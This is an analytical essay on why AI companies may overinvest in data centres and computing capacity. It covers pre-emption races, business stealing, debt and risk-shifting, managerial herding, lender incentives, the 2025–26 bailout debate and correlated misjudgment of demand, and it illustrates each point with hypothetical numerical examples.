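The gap between what firms build and what is worth building is wider when demand for computing is inelastic, meaning that a price cut brings few new sales. A new data centre then mostly takes customers from existing ones and drives down the price, so its owner gains market share but society gains little. When demand is elastic, a new data centre mostly serves people who would otherwise have gone without computing.

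*The AI investment race* argues that early commitment makes a bust more likely. A firm that commits early can no longer invest less if the technology proves disappointing, and if its rivals have also committed early, the whole sector is exposed to the same bad news. The boom can then continue only if the technology proves highly productive. Larger booms also end in deeper busts, partly because firms that have borrowed must sell specialised hardware when few others want it. The BIS's annual report similarly finds that as competition drives capex up, the sector's total payoff minus its investment costs shrinks and could become negative in adverse scenarios.

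These figures are estimates of how large the problem would be if the AI race has the structure that Rungcharoenkitkul assumes, which the paper does not establish. A model in which firms compete for a few dominant positions will produce overinvestment for almost any parameter values. Changing the assumed elasticity of demand can also double the estimate, and demand for AI in 2030 is hard to measure in 2026.

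Circular financing could weaken the rivalry. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, found that 55.2 per cent of the investment AI firms received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Almost half of that investment, by value, was between firms that also did business with each other. Such deals help a lab commit to more computing than it could otherwise afford. But a company that owns part of a rival, as Google owns part of Anthropic, shares in the gains if the rival succeeds, so it has less reason to outspend that rival.

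### Does the winner take most?

One company might come to dominate AI because a lead can reinforce itself. The company with the best model can earn more, buy more computing power and train a better model, and it may also use its AI to speed up its own research. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that grows in this way until rivals cannot catch up. Its report is about competing blocs, but the same feedback could operate between companies. Zuckerberg's worry about building too slowly makes most sense if companies do face something like this.

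So far, however, the market looks more like one in which several firms share the revenue than one with a single winner. Several companies have been selling frontier models at once, and Anthropic grew rapidly while competing with OpenAI and Google. oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, points out that open models, which anyone can download and run, have consistently caught up with the frontier within months. It expects this to last only if the leading companies fail to protect their most advanced capabilities.

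That is reassuring for the leading companies, but less so for the sector's profits. If a rival can match a new model within months, the company that trained it has only those months to charge a high price. Executives may also be spending on the belief that the winner will take most of the market, and they will have spent the money even if that belief is wrong.

### Moving before a rival does

Rivalry affects how much firms spend. It also affects when they spend, because it can destroy the value of waiting for better information.

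Suppose capacity that costs $100 million is equally likely to end up being worth $200 million or $40 million. Buying now brings an average profit of $20 million, but half the time the company loses $60 million. A company without rivals would do better to wait a year and buy only if the news is good, for an average profit of $50 million.

Now suppose the market has room for only one company, and a rival may get there first. Waiting is worth $50 million multiplied by the chance that the opportunity is still there. If the company thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the rival will take it, buying now is better. The company then has good reason to give up a strategy that could not lose money for one that loses money half the time. These figures are hypothetical and ignore interest.

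In a 1985 article in the Review of Economic Studies, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modeled two firms that can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. The firm that adopts first earns more until the other follows. Each would like to adopt first, at the moment when the technology has become cheap enough to make that most profitable. But if one firm plans to adopt then, the other can gain by adopting slightly earlier, and the first can foresee this and move earlier still. The process stops only at a date so early that the high cost of adopting cancels the advantage of going first.

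Steven Grenadier applied the idea to investments whose future value is uncertain. In a 1996 article on property development, he showed that developers who fear a competitor will build first can start building even as demand falls, which may explain why so many offices open during a slump. In a 2002 article, he showed that as the number of competing firms rises, the chance to wait loses nearly all its value, and firms invest as soon as they expect to do slightly better than break even.

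Companies in the AI build-out compete for a limited supply of sites with grid connections and for next year's chip output. A company that signs first leaves less for its rivals, so companies have a reason to rush even if customers don't care which AI they used first and no single company wins the market for AI models.

Waiting also has advantages, even among rivals. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled companies deciding when to release an AI system that may prove unsafe. Some rush to gain the advantage of releasing first, while others wait to learn from a rival's experience without bearing its risks. The model covers AI releases rather than data centres, but companies building data centres can learn from rivals in much the same way. A company that orders later sees which products customers pay for, and it usually gets better chips for its money. Pre-emption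 pushes firms to invest too early only where the advantage of moving first outweighs the benefits of waiting.

### Taking customers from rivals

A company can overspend even when it is not racing anyone to a prize or a building site. N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston explained how in a 1986 article on free entry, where any firm can enter a market if it expects a profit. A new firm gains some sales by serving new customers and some by taking customers from existing firms, which economists call business stealing. Both kinds of sale bring the new firm income, but society gains much less from the customers who switch. If each firm must also pay a large fixed cost to enter, too many firms may enter.

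Training an AI model is a fixed cost of this kind, because a lab has to pay it before serving any customers. Suppose a new lab spends $30 billion to train a model and, for simplicity, can then serve customers at no further cost. It earns $40 billion in revenue, so it makes a profit of $10 billion. But $25 billion of that revenue comes from customers who used to pay other labs for much the same service. The industry's revenue has risen by only $15 billion while its costs have risen by $30 billion, so its total profit has fallen by $15 billion.

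Mankiw and Whinston also explained why the problem might be smaller, or even reversed. A new firm's product may differ from those already on sale, and customers may value the added choice at more than they pay for it. Competition may also lower prices. If the new lab's model is better at biology than any other, or forces other labs to charge less, customers could gain more than the $15 billion the industry lost. Business stealing is most wasteful when labs spend heavily on models that customers can hardly tell apart.

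Established companies can also spend to keep rivals from taking their customers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes part of the hyperscalers' capex as defensive, because they may lose business customers and partnerships with AI labs if they don't invest. Such spending pays off, by the paper's test, if a year's AI revenue covers that year's share of the equipment's cost, the cost of running it, and a return on the money invested.

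A hypothetical data centre costs $100 billion, lasts five years and costs $10 billion a year to run, and its investors expect a 10 per cent annual return. It needs $40 billion a year in revenue, of which $20 billion recovers the initial cost, $10 billion covers running costs and $10 billion goes to investors. If competition makes the equipment obsolete after three years, the required revenue rises to about $53 billion a year.

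Defensive spending is hard to judge by this test because its benefit is revenue the company would otherwise have lost. Google might spend $40 billion a year on AI and earn only $20 billion from it, but keep $30 billion in search advertising revenue that would have gone to a rival. For Google and its lenders, that is a sound investment. But if the rival also spends $40 billion a year to win that advertising, the two companies together spend $80 billion a year, partly to compete for revenue that Google already had.

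### Companies that are behind

A firm's position in a race can affect how much risk it takes. Suppose an AI lab is five points behind the leader on some measure that customers care about. A safe research project would improve its model by three points. A risky one has a one in five chance of improving it by ten points and otherwise does nothing. The risky project adds only two points on average, but it is the only one that can put the lab ahead. If most of the revenue goes to the leader, the trailing lab should take the risky project, while the leader should play safe. Axel Anderson and Luís Cabral derived a result of this kind in a 2007 article on competitors who choose how much risk to take.

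The evidence from real competitions is mixed. Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks (1996) studied 334 American mutual funds, which attract more money if they rank highly at the end of the year. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their risk more than funds that were ahead. Jeffrey Busse repeated the analysis in 2001 with daily instead of monthly returns, and the difference disappeared. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) measured risk more cleanly, using the weights that professional weightlifters announced before each attempt. Lifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, while those far behind were more cautious.

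Meta resembles a competitor just behind the leaders. Many observers thought in 2025 that its models were falling behind, and it responded by setting up a superintelligence laboratory, offering researchers multi-million-dollar pay, and committing at least $600 billion to American data centres and operations through 2028, according to Fortune. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg was still defending the spending in an August 2026 essay. One company is weak evidence for a general rule, and Meta is unusual because it can pay for much of its gamble from profits. A lab equally far behind but reliant on investors would pose a greater risk to its lenders.

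Being behind can also make a company spend less. In Tullock's contest, a firm that gets less from each dollar than its rivals do has less reason to compete and may drop out. If several weaker labs gave up early, total spending could fall.

### If the prize grows with spending

The contest model's least realistic assumption is that the prize is fixed. More computing lets companies serve more people and train better models, so the revenue available to the industry should grow as it builds. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue grew 82 per cent in a year on strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. Growth at that rate is hard to explain if companies are only taking customers from one another.

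*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that the amount companies are investing is consistent with between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030. If growth is near the top of that range, even reckless spending might pay off. But the method treats investment as a sign of what companies expect to earn, so it will overstate growth if rivalry makes companies invest more than the industry's expected returns justify.

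In another hypothetical example, the prize firms compete for, the industry's total revenue, grows with capacity. Revenue doubles each time capacity quadruples, so $100 billion of capacity earns $200 billion and $400 billion of capacity earns $400 billion. Firms share the revenue in proportion to what they build, and all of the capacity is useful. With this pattern of demand, customers value the service at twice what they pay. The table compares three outcomes, in billions of dollars.

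| Who decides | Spending | Revenue | Industry profit | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company controls the industry | 100 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Five rivals | 324 | 360 | 36 | 396 |
| A planner who counts customers' gains | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Together, the five rivals spend more than three times as much as a single company would and earn about a third of the profit. But overinvestment should be judged by the combined return to society, and by that measure they invest slightly too little, because each holds back a little to keep prices up.

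The five rivals are nevertheless more fragile than the single company. They would lose money if revenue fell more than 10 per cent below what they expected, while the single company would break even on half the revenue it expected. Competition has made society richer but brought the companies closer to default. *Of AI bubbles and crashes*, a column on VoxEU, similarly argues that an innovation bubble can bring real benefits even if investors lose heavily, provided they financed it with shares rather than debt.

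*The AI investment race* finds overinvestment where this example does not because some of the spending in its model goes towards winning a dominant position. Which result fits better depends on what an additional dollar of AI spending buys. Building a data centre to serve new customers is closer to the example in the table, while a training run that lets one lab overtake another for three months is closer to Tullock's contest. AI companies do both, often with the same chips, and they don't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell how much they spend on each.

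Total spending might also be lower if there were fewer firms. With two firms in the example instead of five, total spending would be $225 billion instead of $324 billion, and profits would be $75 billion instead of $36 billion. The cloud computing market is concentrated enough to make such restraint plausible, but there was little sign of it in 2026, when the hyperscalers were raising their capex quickly and still could not meet demand.

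Suppliers could restrain the build-out instead. If chip makers expand slowly, AI companies cannot build much more however fiercely they compete. They bid up the price of the available chips, and part of their spending becomes profit for Nvidia and its suppliers. The spending figures then overstate the waste to society, because paying more for the same chips uses no more steel, power or labour. But the AI companies are no safer, because they owe just as much as if the money had bought more chips and have less computing to earn it back with.

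## Why owners, managers and lenders may not hold spending back

Amodei suggested that some of his rivals had not worked through the numbers. A company that does so carefully can still overextend itself, because the people who decide how much to spend may not bear the full loss if they are wrong.

### Owners and limited liability

When a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they don't have to pay its debts. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) pointed out that this rule, known as limited liability, moves some of the risk from shareholders to lenders but does not remove any of it.

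A hypothetical firm owes $100 million and has to choose between two plans. The safe plan will bring in $110 million. The gamble has a 40 per cent chance of bringing in $200 million and otherwise brings in nothing. The table shows what the owners and lenders can each expect on average.

| | Safe plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Owners receive | $10 million | $40 million |
| Lenders receive | $100 million | $40 million |
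| Total | $110 million | $80 million |

The gamble is worth $30 million less in total, but the owners expect $30 million more from it, because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. Economists call this risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling compared it to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own.

The owners' temptation to gamble depends on how much the firm owes. If its debt is D, in millions of dollars, the owners expect 110 − D from the safe plan and 0.4 × (200 − D) from the gamble. These are equal when D is 50. With less debt, the owners prefer the safe plan, because they would be gambling mostly with their own money. They would also prefer the safe plan if the firm owed $100 million but had more than $50 million from another business that its lenders could claim.

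Risk-shifting therefore hardly applies to Microsoft or Google, which could repay their debts from other profits even if AI failed. They may still overspend, but their shareholders would pay for most of it. This exception could weaken. The BIS found that the largest hyperscalers' AI commitments were growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow (the cash left over after investment), and that some were borrowing to cover the difference.

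AI labs are a mixed case. They have raised a lot of money by selling shares, so their owners have plenty to lose. But they owe fixed sums under take-or-pay contracts, which work much like debt, and other companies have borrowed on their behalf. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited almost $100 billion of borrowing to build data centres for OpenAI.

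Lenders can see the temptation too. As Jensen and Meckling put it, nobody will lend $100 million to an entrepreneur who has put in only $10,000. In the example, lenders who foresaw the gamble would lend the firm only $40 million against a promise to repay $100 million, ignoring interest. Because the temptation reduces how much they can borrow, the owners have good reason to accept covenants, which are loan terms that restrict what a borrower may do. Covenants do restrain firms, but Jensen and Meckling thought that complete protection would require terms so detailed that the lenders would almost be running the firm. It is easy to write a covenant that limits how much a neocloud borrows, but much harder to write one that specifies how much computing capacity will be prudent in 2028.

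Customers can also restrain a company. Jensen and Meckling gave the example of the 1970s computer industry, where buyers of large computers relied on the maker for repairs and new software. A maker that looked likely to fail would therefore lose sales. Businesses that build products on a lab's models have a similar reason to avoid a lab in financial trouble, though switching models is usually easier than replacing a mainframe was.

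### Debt and more aggressive rivals

Risk-shifting can also affect how firms compete. In another hypothetical example, a company is considering one more data centre before it knows whether demand will be strong or weak, which are equally likely. The data centre will add $30 million to profit if demand is strong and lose $50 million if it is weak. A company without debt should not build it, because it would lose $10 million on average.

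A company may have so much debt that weak demand will bankrupt it whether it builds or not. Its owners will get nothing in that case, so the extra $50 million loss makes no difference to them. If demand is strong, they gain $30 million, so they should build.

Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, applied this to two competing firms. The firms first choose how much to borrow, then how much to produce, and only then learn how profitable the market is. A firm that has borrowed more will produce more, for the same reason that the indebted company builds its data centre. Its rival expects this and produces less, because the extra output leaves less demand for its own. Borrowing therefore gives a firm an advantage, so both firms have a reason to do it. When both borrow, they produce more than would maximise their joint profit. Brander and Lewis called this a "magnified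 version" of the prisoner's dilemma, the trap that leads rivals to outspend one another. They concluded that shareholders might do better if lenders ran all the firms in an industry.

Brander and Lewis's model leaves out some things that matter for AI. It assumes that firms have already built their factories and are deciding only how much to produce, whereas AI companies are deciding how much to build. It also ignores debt covenants. The result reverses if extra output is most valuable in bad times. Advertising might work this way, because a company may need it most when demand is weak.

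In other economic models, debt makes firms less aggressive, and in some it can make them either more or less aggressive (Povel and Raith, 2004). For example, a rich company might cut its prices to drive an indebted rival out of business, which gives the rival a reason to be careful. Judith Chevalier found evidence of such caution in a 1995 study of American supermarkets. When a chain took on heavy debt in a buyout, its competitors' share prices tended to rise, which suggests that investors expected it to compete less hard. The neoclouds compete with much richer hyperscalers, so debt might make them cautious too. CoreWeave's rapid growth suggests that debt has not yet made it cautious, at least while lenders are willing to keep funding it.

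### Managers who stay with the crowd

Managers often have more to lose than shareholders, who can spread their money over many companies. A manager whose company goes bankrupt may lose a job, a reputation and the value of skills that are useful only there. This should make managers cautious, but their caution also depends on whether other managers make the same mistake.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments even when they have good private reasons not to. In their model, able managers tend to notice the same facts, while less able ones are misled in different ways. A manager who makes the same choice as everyone else therefore looks able, and is blamed less if it turns out badly because able managers probably made it too. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000)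 showed that managers in this model would usually copy one another even if able managers did not tend to notice the same facts.

A hypothetical manager thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the industry is building too much. If she builds too and the industry is wrong, she has a 10 per cent chance of losing her job. If she holds back and the industry is right, she has a 50 per cent chance of losing it. Her overall chance of losing her job is therefore 6 per cent if she builds and 20 per cent if she holds back. Holding back would be safer for her only if she were more than 83 per cent sure that the industry was wrong.

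Some managers may be expanding despite doubts they keep to themselves. A company's shareholders, seeing several companies expand, may conclude that each has independent evidence of strong demand.

The best evidence for this behaviour comes from investment managers. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found in 1999 that young managers of American mutual funds were more likely to lose their jobs if they departed from the usual choices, and that they held more conventional portfolios than older managers. Nobody has shown the same for executives who buy computing capacity. If they do behave this way, a whole industry could still take the same risk together, because concern for reputation would only stop managers from taking far bigger risks than their competitors.

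### Control and pay at AI companies

Fear of dismissal matters less at companies where nobody can easily dismiss the person in charge. Meta's filings for 2025 show that Zuckerberg controlled about 61 per cent of its votes, mainly through shares that carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of Alphabet's votes. All three can keep their positions without copying other companies, but other shareholders cannot outvote them if they spend too much.

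OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual arrangements. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares can choose most of Anthropic's directors. These boards could put caution ahead of growth, but they may find that hard in practice. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. That dispute was not about computing contracts, but it showed how little a board can do if employees side with the chief executive.

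Employees at the labs often own a lot of stock. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) put OpenAI's stock compensation at $1.5 million per employee. Stock loses value when a company does badly, so employees who own it have some reason to want caution. Stock options give them less reason, because an option gains value when the share price rises but can never be worth less than zero. Option holders are in much the same position as the owners in the gambling example.

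A founder's own wealth is probably a stronger restraint. Most of Zuckerberg's fortune is in Meta shares, so he would lose far more from a ruinous decision than an investor who owns a little of everything. But he could lose half his fortune without having to live differently. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. If so, he had no shares that would gain value if the company grew or lose it if the company failed.

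In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, Warren quoted Altman as saying that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year. The quotation is harsher than the original remark, which Altman made at Stanford University in 2024, because he went on to say that OpenAI had to be able to pay its bills.

It is hard to tell whether founder control and executive pay have affected how much AI companies spend. Microsoft and Amazon have no founder with a majority of the votes, yet they have been spending on a similar scale to Meta and Google.

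### Investors who fear falling behind

Companies could not expand this quickly if investors refused to fund them. *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) models investors who are rational and dislike risk, but who care how their wealth compares with other people's. In the model, they may keep investing even when they expect to lose money on average.

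Envy need not explain this, because people of similar age who live in the same area compete for the same houses and childcare. If most of them own AI shares and AI succeeds, they will bid up the prices, and anyone without AI shares may no longer be able to afford to live there. The shares work like insurance because they pay out when living there becomes more expensive. People buy home insurance even though the average customer pays in more than they get back, and they may accept a poor average return on AI shares for the same reason. "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich," DeMarzo told Rigoglioso (2007), who described the research for Stanford's business school.

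In the model, investors can put so much into a new technology that its expected return becomes negative. The effect is stronger for riskier technologies, because they create larger gaps between people who invested and people who did not. *Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2008) extended the idea to financial markets and found that investors could crowd into a bubble even when it was likely to burst and cost them a lot of money.

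The argument fits AI unusually well, since many people worry that AI will reduce their wages while making its owners rich. But it applies only to investors who compete with one another for the same things. A foreign pension fund that doesn't mind missing the boom has no reason to accept a negative return, and if such investors hold enough money, they can sell until prices become reasonable. No one has measured how much of the money going into AI comes from each kind of investor.

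### Why lenders still lend

Lenders have the most obvious reason to restrain a borrower, because they get nothing extra if AI succeeds spectacularly and can lose most of their money if it fails. CoreWeave's early lenders had to decide whether its customers and chips made up for that risk.

In early 2023, senior executives at Blackstone, one of the world's largest investment firms, debated whether to lend billions of dollars to CoreWeave, then little known, according to Campbell, in *How CoreWeave's Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning*. That August, Blackstone and another investment firm, Magnetar, led a $2.3 billion loan with Nvidia chips as collateral. The interest rate was more than nine percentage points above the usual benchmark, according to CoreWeave's 2025 share prospectus. In May 2024 the same two firms led a second facility of up to $7.5 billion. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland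 Advises CoreWeave on $7.5 Billion Debt Financing Facility* (2024) lists BlackRock and the Canadian pension manager CDPQ among the other participants, and says the money was for computing that customers had already ordered. Microsoft accounted for 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. The lenders were relying largely on Microsoft, which has one of the best credit ratings in the world.

A hypothetical loan shows why lending to a neocloud can be good business. The neocloud buys $100 million of chips and borrows $75 million of that at 11 per cent interest, to be repaid in four equal yearly payments of $24.2 million. A customer has signed a take-or-pay contract that leaves the neocloud with $30 million a year after running costs. If the customer pays for two years and then fails, and the neocloud fails with it, the lender is still owed $41.4 million. It takes the chips and sells them for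 $30 million. With the two payments it has already received, the lender has collected $78.3 million, which is $3.3 million more than it lent.

Quick repayment protects the lender. If the neocloud had paid only interest, the lender would have received $16.5 million by then and still be owed the full $75 million. Selling the chips for $30 million would bring its total to $46.5 million, well short of what it lent. The chips might also sell for much less, because a customer is most likely to fail when demand for computing is weak.

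Many of the people who approve loans do not bear all of the risk. Blackstone lent through funds that it manages for clients, so it earns fees while the clients bear most of any loss. Banks can earn a fee for arranging a loan and then sell most of it to other investors. In a hypothetical case, a bank arranges a $1 billion loan for a fee of $20 million, keeps a tenth and sells the rest. The interest includes $20 million to compensate for the risk of default, but the true expected loss is $50 million, so the lenders can expect to lose $30 million overall. The buyers bear $27 million of that and the bank bears $3 million, but its fee leaves the bank $17 million ahead on average.

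Benjamin Keys and colleagues found in 2010 that, among similar American mortgages, those that were easier for lenders to sell defaulted more often, which suggested that lenders had checked them less carefully. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman later disputed this interpretation. Loan buyers can protect themselves by insisting that the bank keep a large share of the loan, and a bank that sells bad loans will struggle to sell others.

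Competition between lenders can also make them less cautious. CoreWeave said its financing showed an "insatiable market appetite" for AI infrastructure, according to ABF Journal. Within a few days in April 2026, the company signed tens of billions of dollars of customer commitments and took on several kinds of debt (Estrada, 2026).

CoreWeave has also found a way around one of its covenants. Its business brought in $2.75 billion in cash in 2024, but it spent $8.7 billion on data centres and chips, so it needed to keep borrowing. One of its main loans barred it from taking on more debt until it had repaid that loan. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave set up a separate company, which it controls, to borrow instead. Such companies are common in project finance, and they can protect the new lender by keeping its collateral separate from the rest of the business. But the arrangement still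 increased CoreWeave's total obligations, which the older lender had wanted to limit.

Lenders may also accept a weak borrower if a stronger company promises to pay, as Broadcom did for the chips that Anthropic leases. In July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio, according to Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026), in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*. The guarantee would have allowed the project's developer, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank, to borrow on better terms. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reported a further $350 billion of chip financing. Nvidia stood to benefit because the project would buy its chips. By late August, however, it had reduced its proposed initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to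 Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*.

### Expecting a rescue

Governments could discourage overextension by making clear that they will not rescue companies that fail, but they may change their minds if many fail at once. Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole analysed this problem in "Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts" (American Economic Review, 2012). They were writing about banks, but the reasoning also applies to other firms with debts to refinance.

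Suppose ten companies can each choose a safe plan or a risky one. The safe plan earns $10 million. The risky plan earns $30 million if AI revenue arrives on time and loses $40 million if it is late. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the risky plan loses $5 million on average. If revenue is late, it is late for all ten companies.

Now suppose the government will cover the losses if at least six companies are in trouble, because so many failures would damage the economy. A company that expects at least five others to take the risk can then expect to earn $15 million by joining them, which is more than it would earn by playing safe. No company gains by changing its plan alone if all ten take the risk, or if all ten play safe, since the government would not rescue a company that failed alone. The companies could therefore end up in either position, depending on what they expect the others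 to do.

In Farhi and Tirole's model, the government can help companies without paying them directly, by lowering interest rates so that every firm can refinance its debts more cheaply. A central bank might well cut rates in a bust to protect jobs, even if it had no wish to help AI companies.

### The backstop dispute

Government support for the AI build-out became a public argument in November 2025. OpenAI had written to the White House about it twice that year, according to Warren's letter to Altman. In March it asked for tax credits, loans and other help for companies building AI infrastructure. In October it asked the government to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and proposed grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers of data-centre equipment.

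On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in an interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" to help finance chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." She later wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the United States had at least five major companies developing frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place (Newsio, 2025). Altman replied that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions (Tom's Hardware, 2025). He distinguished data-centre guarantees from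 support for American chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees. Officials then said that a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

Sacks argued that a failed lab's customers could switch to another, which is a good reason not to rescue a single lab. It is less convincing if several labs fail together, the case Farhi and Tirole describe. In her November letter, Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that the government would have to step in. Her evidence was OpenAI's borrowing, its deals and its requests for support. This is consistent with such a plan, but also with a company wanting cheaper financing, as most companies do.

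In June 2026 Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal promoted the AI Bubble Transparency Act, a bill to give regulators and Congress more information about the risks of AI debt (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The administration has continued to reject a rescue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that AI would not get a bailout (Mark, 2026, *The credit cracks are spreading from empty offices to the AI boom*). In October he dismissed the idea that the boom poses a "systemic" risk to the economy (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*).

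The government does support the industry in other ways. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits for data centres, direct investments in AI companies and a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to supply power for Microsoft's data centres. By November 2026 Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies (Kyrylenko, 2026, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*). The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to rule out a rescue in all circumstances. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) used "bailout" more broadly, to describe a permitting bill that they said was full of giveaways to the AI sector. Faster permits would make data centres cheaper or quicker to build,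 but they would not cover a company's debts if its revenue came late. Government stakes might matter more, because the government would lose money if it let a company it partly owned fail.

Some commentators reject the comparison with banks. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that no technology company is too big to fail, and that failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley. Bank failures are unusually dangerous because depositors can lose access to their money overnight, whereas customers of a failed lab could probably switch to another company's models. But if banks, insurers and pension funds had lent heavily to AI companies, a government might rescue the lenders instead.

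A possible government rescue gives a company's owners little encouragement to gamble if it would wipe out most of their investment. When the American government rescued General Motors in 2009, the company kept operating, but its existing shareholders lost almost everything. Lenders have more reason to hope for protection, and if they expect it, they will charge less interest and check borrowers less carefully.

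## Why many firms misjudge demand at the same time

Owners who risk only their own money and expect no rescue will still build too much if they overestimate demand. The damage is greater if they all do so together. Suppose ten equally large firms each forecast their own sales, and a typical forecast is wrong by 30 per cent. If the errors are independent, the overestimates and underestimates will partly cancel out, and the typical error for the industry will be about 9 per cent. If all ten rely on the same forecast, the industry's typical error will still be 30 per cent.

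Firms in a new industry often have the same information because they read the same news and market reports. They may also take one another's spending as a sign of strong demand, which makes them more optimistic and leads them to invest more.

Economists disagree about whether firms have to be foolish to misjudge demand at the same time. Some argue that nobody can know how large a new market is until it stops growing, so a crash can follow from sensible decisions. Others argue that firms respond to high prices and forget that their rivals are doing the same.

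### Learning the limit by reaching it

*Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira 1997, published in the Journal of Monetary Economics in 1999) explains how many firms can misjudge demand at the same time even when investors are rational. In the model, the profits from a new technology grow for an unknown length of time and then level off. Investors know how likely it is that growth will stop on any given date, and they interpret the news correctly.

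A hypothetical share pays a dividend of $1 this year. The dividend will rise by $1 a year until it reaches a ceiling, then stay there for good. The ceiling is equally likely to be $1, $2, $3, $4 or $5, and investors discover it only when a year passes without an increase. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a permanent dividend of $1 is worth $10, so the share is worth ten times the ceiling once investors know it.

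The price before then is easiest to find by working backwards. When the dividend reaches $5, it cannot rise further, and the share is worth $50. When the dividend is $4, the ceiling is equally likely to be $4 or $5, so the share's price is $45, the average of the $40 and $50 it could be worth. The same reasoning gives the earlier prices.

| Dividend reached | Price while growth may continue | Price once growth has stopped | Fall in price |
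|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $28.26 | $10 | 65% |
| $2 | $34.11 | $20 | 41% |
| $3 | $39.70 | $30 | 24% |
| $4 | $45.00 | $40 | 11% |
| $5 | $50.00 | $50 | None |

Each increase in the dividend raises the price because it rules out the lowest remaining ceiling. When the dividend fails to rise, investors rule out all the higher ceilings at once, and the price crashes even though the company is earning as much as before. This doesn't mean that anybody overpaid. Someone who buys at $28.26 has a four in five chance of making 28 per cent over the next year and a one in five chance of losing 61 per cent, an average gain of 10 per cent, which equals the interest rate.

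In a fuller version of the model, companies also decide how much to invest. Capital beyond some economy-wide limit produces nothing. Until companies reach that limit, new capital is worth more than it costs, so they invest as fast as they can. When they reach it, share prices crash, but companies recognise the limit immediately and stop investing, so they don't build excess capacity even though share prices overshoot. The model has no lead time, so no company still has capacity on order when demand levels off.

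Zeira shows that a boom can also end in a crash when new investors are entering the stock market and nobody knows how many there are. This might happen after a government frees its financial markets, as Chile began to do in 1974. Chile's share prices, adjusted for inflation, rose about tenfold between the end of 1975 and June 1980, then fell by about 60 per cent by the start of 1983. They were still four times as high as in 1975, which fits the model's prediction that prices settle above where they began. But Zeira chose Chile and the American crashes of 1929 and 1987 from a list of known booms and crashes. Zeira also accepts that irrational speculation made such episodes worse.

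### When capacity overshoots too

In Barbarino and Jovanovic (2007), *Shakeouts and Market Crashes*, firms also misjudge demand when they decide how much to build. Customers will pay a fixed price for each unit of output up to some unknown quantity, and nothing for output beyond it. Firms cannot undo their investments, and they keep expanding while they can sell everything they make. They learn the size of the market only after they have built too much for it. The price then collapses, which hurts the firms that built early as much as those that built last.

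Investors in this model can rationally become more optimistic as the industry grows. Most new markets turn out to be small, but a few become enormous. A market that has already outgrown the small ones is more likely to become enormous, so the chance that the next unit of capacity will exceed demand keeps falling. If expanding faster also makes new capacity more expensive, share prices rise until the crash.

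An earlier version, Barbarino and Jovanovic (2004), fitted the model to the American telecoms industry from the early 1970s. In the fitted model, if a market has absorbed a capacity of k, the chance that it can also absorb a larger capacity K is

(k / K)^0.57

The chance that a market is too small for another unit therefore falls from 33 per cent after it has absorbed one unit to 5 per cent after it has absorbed ten.

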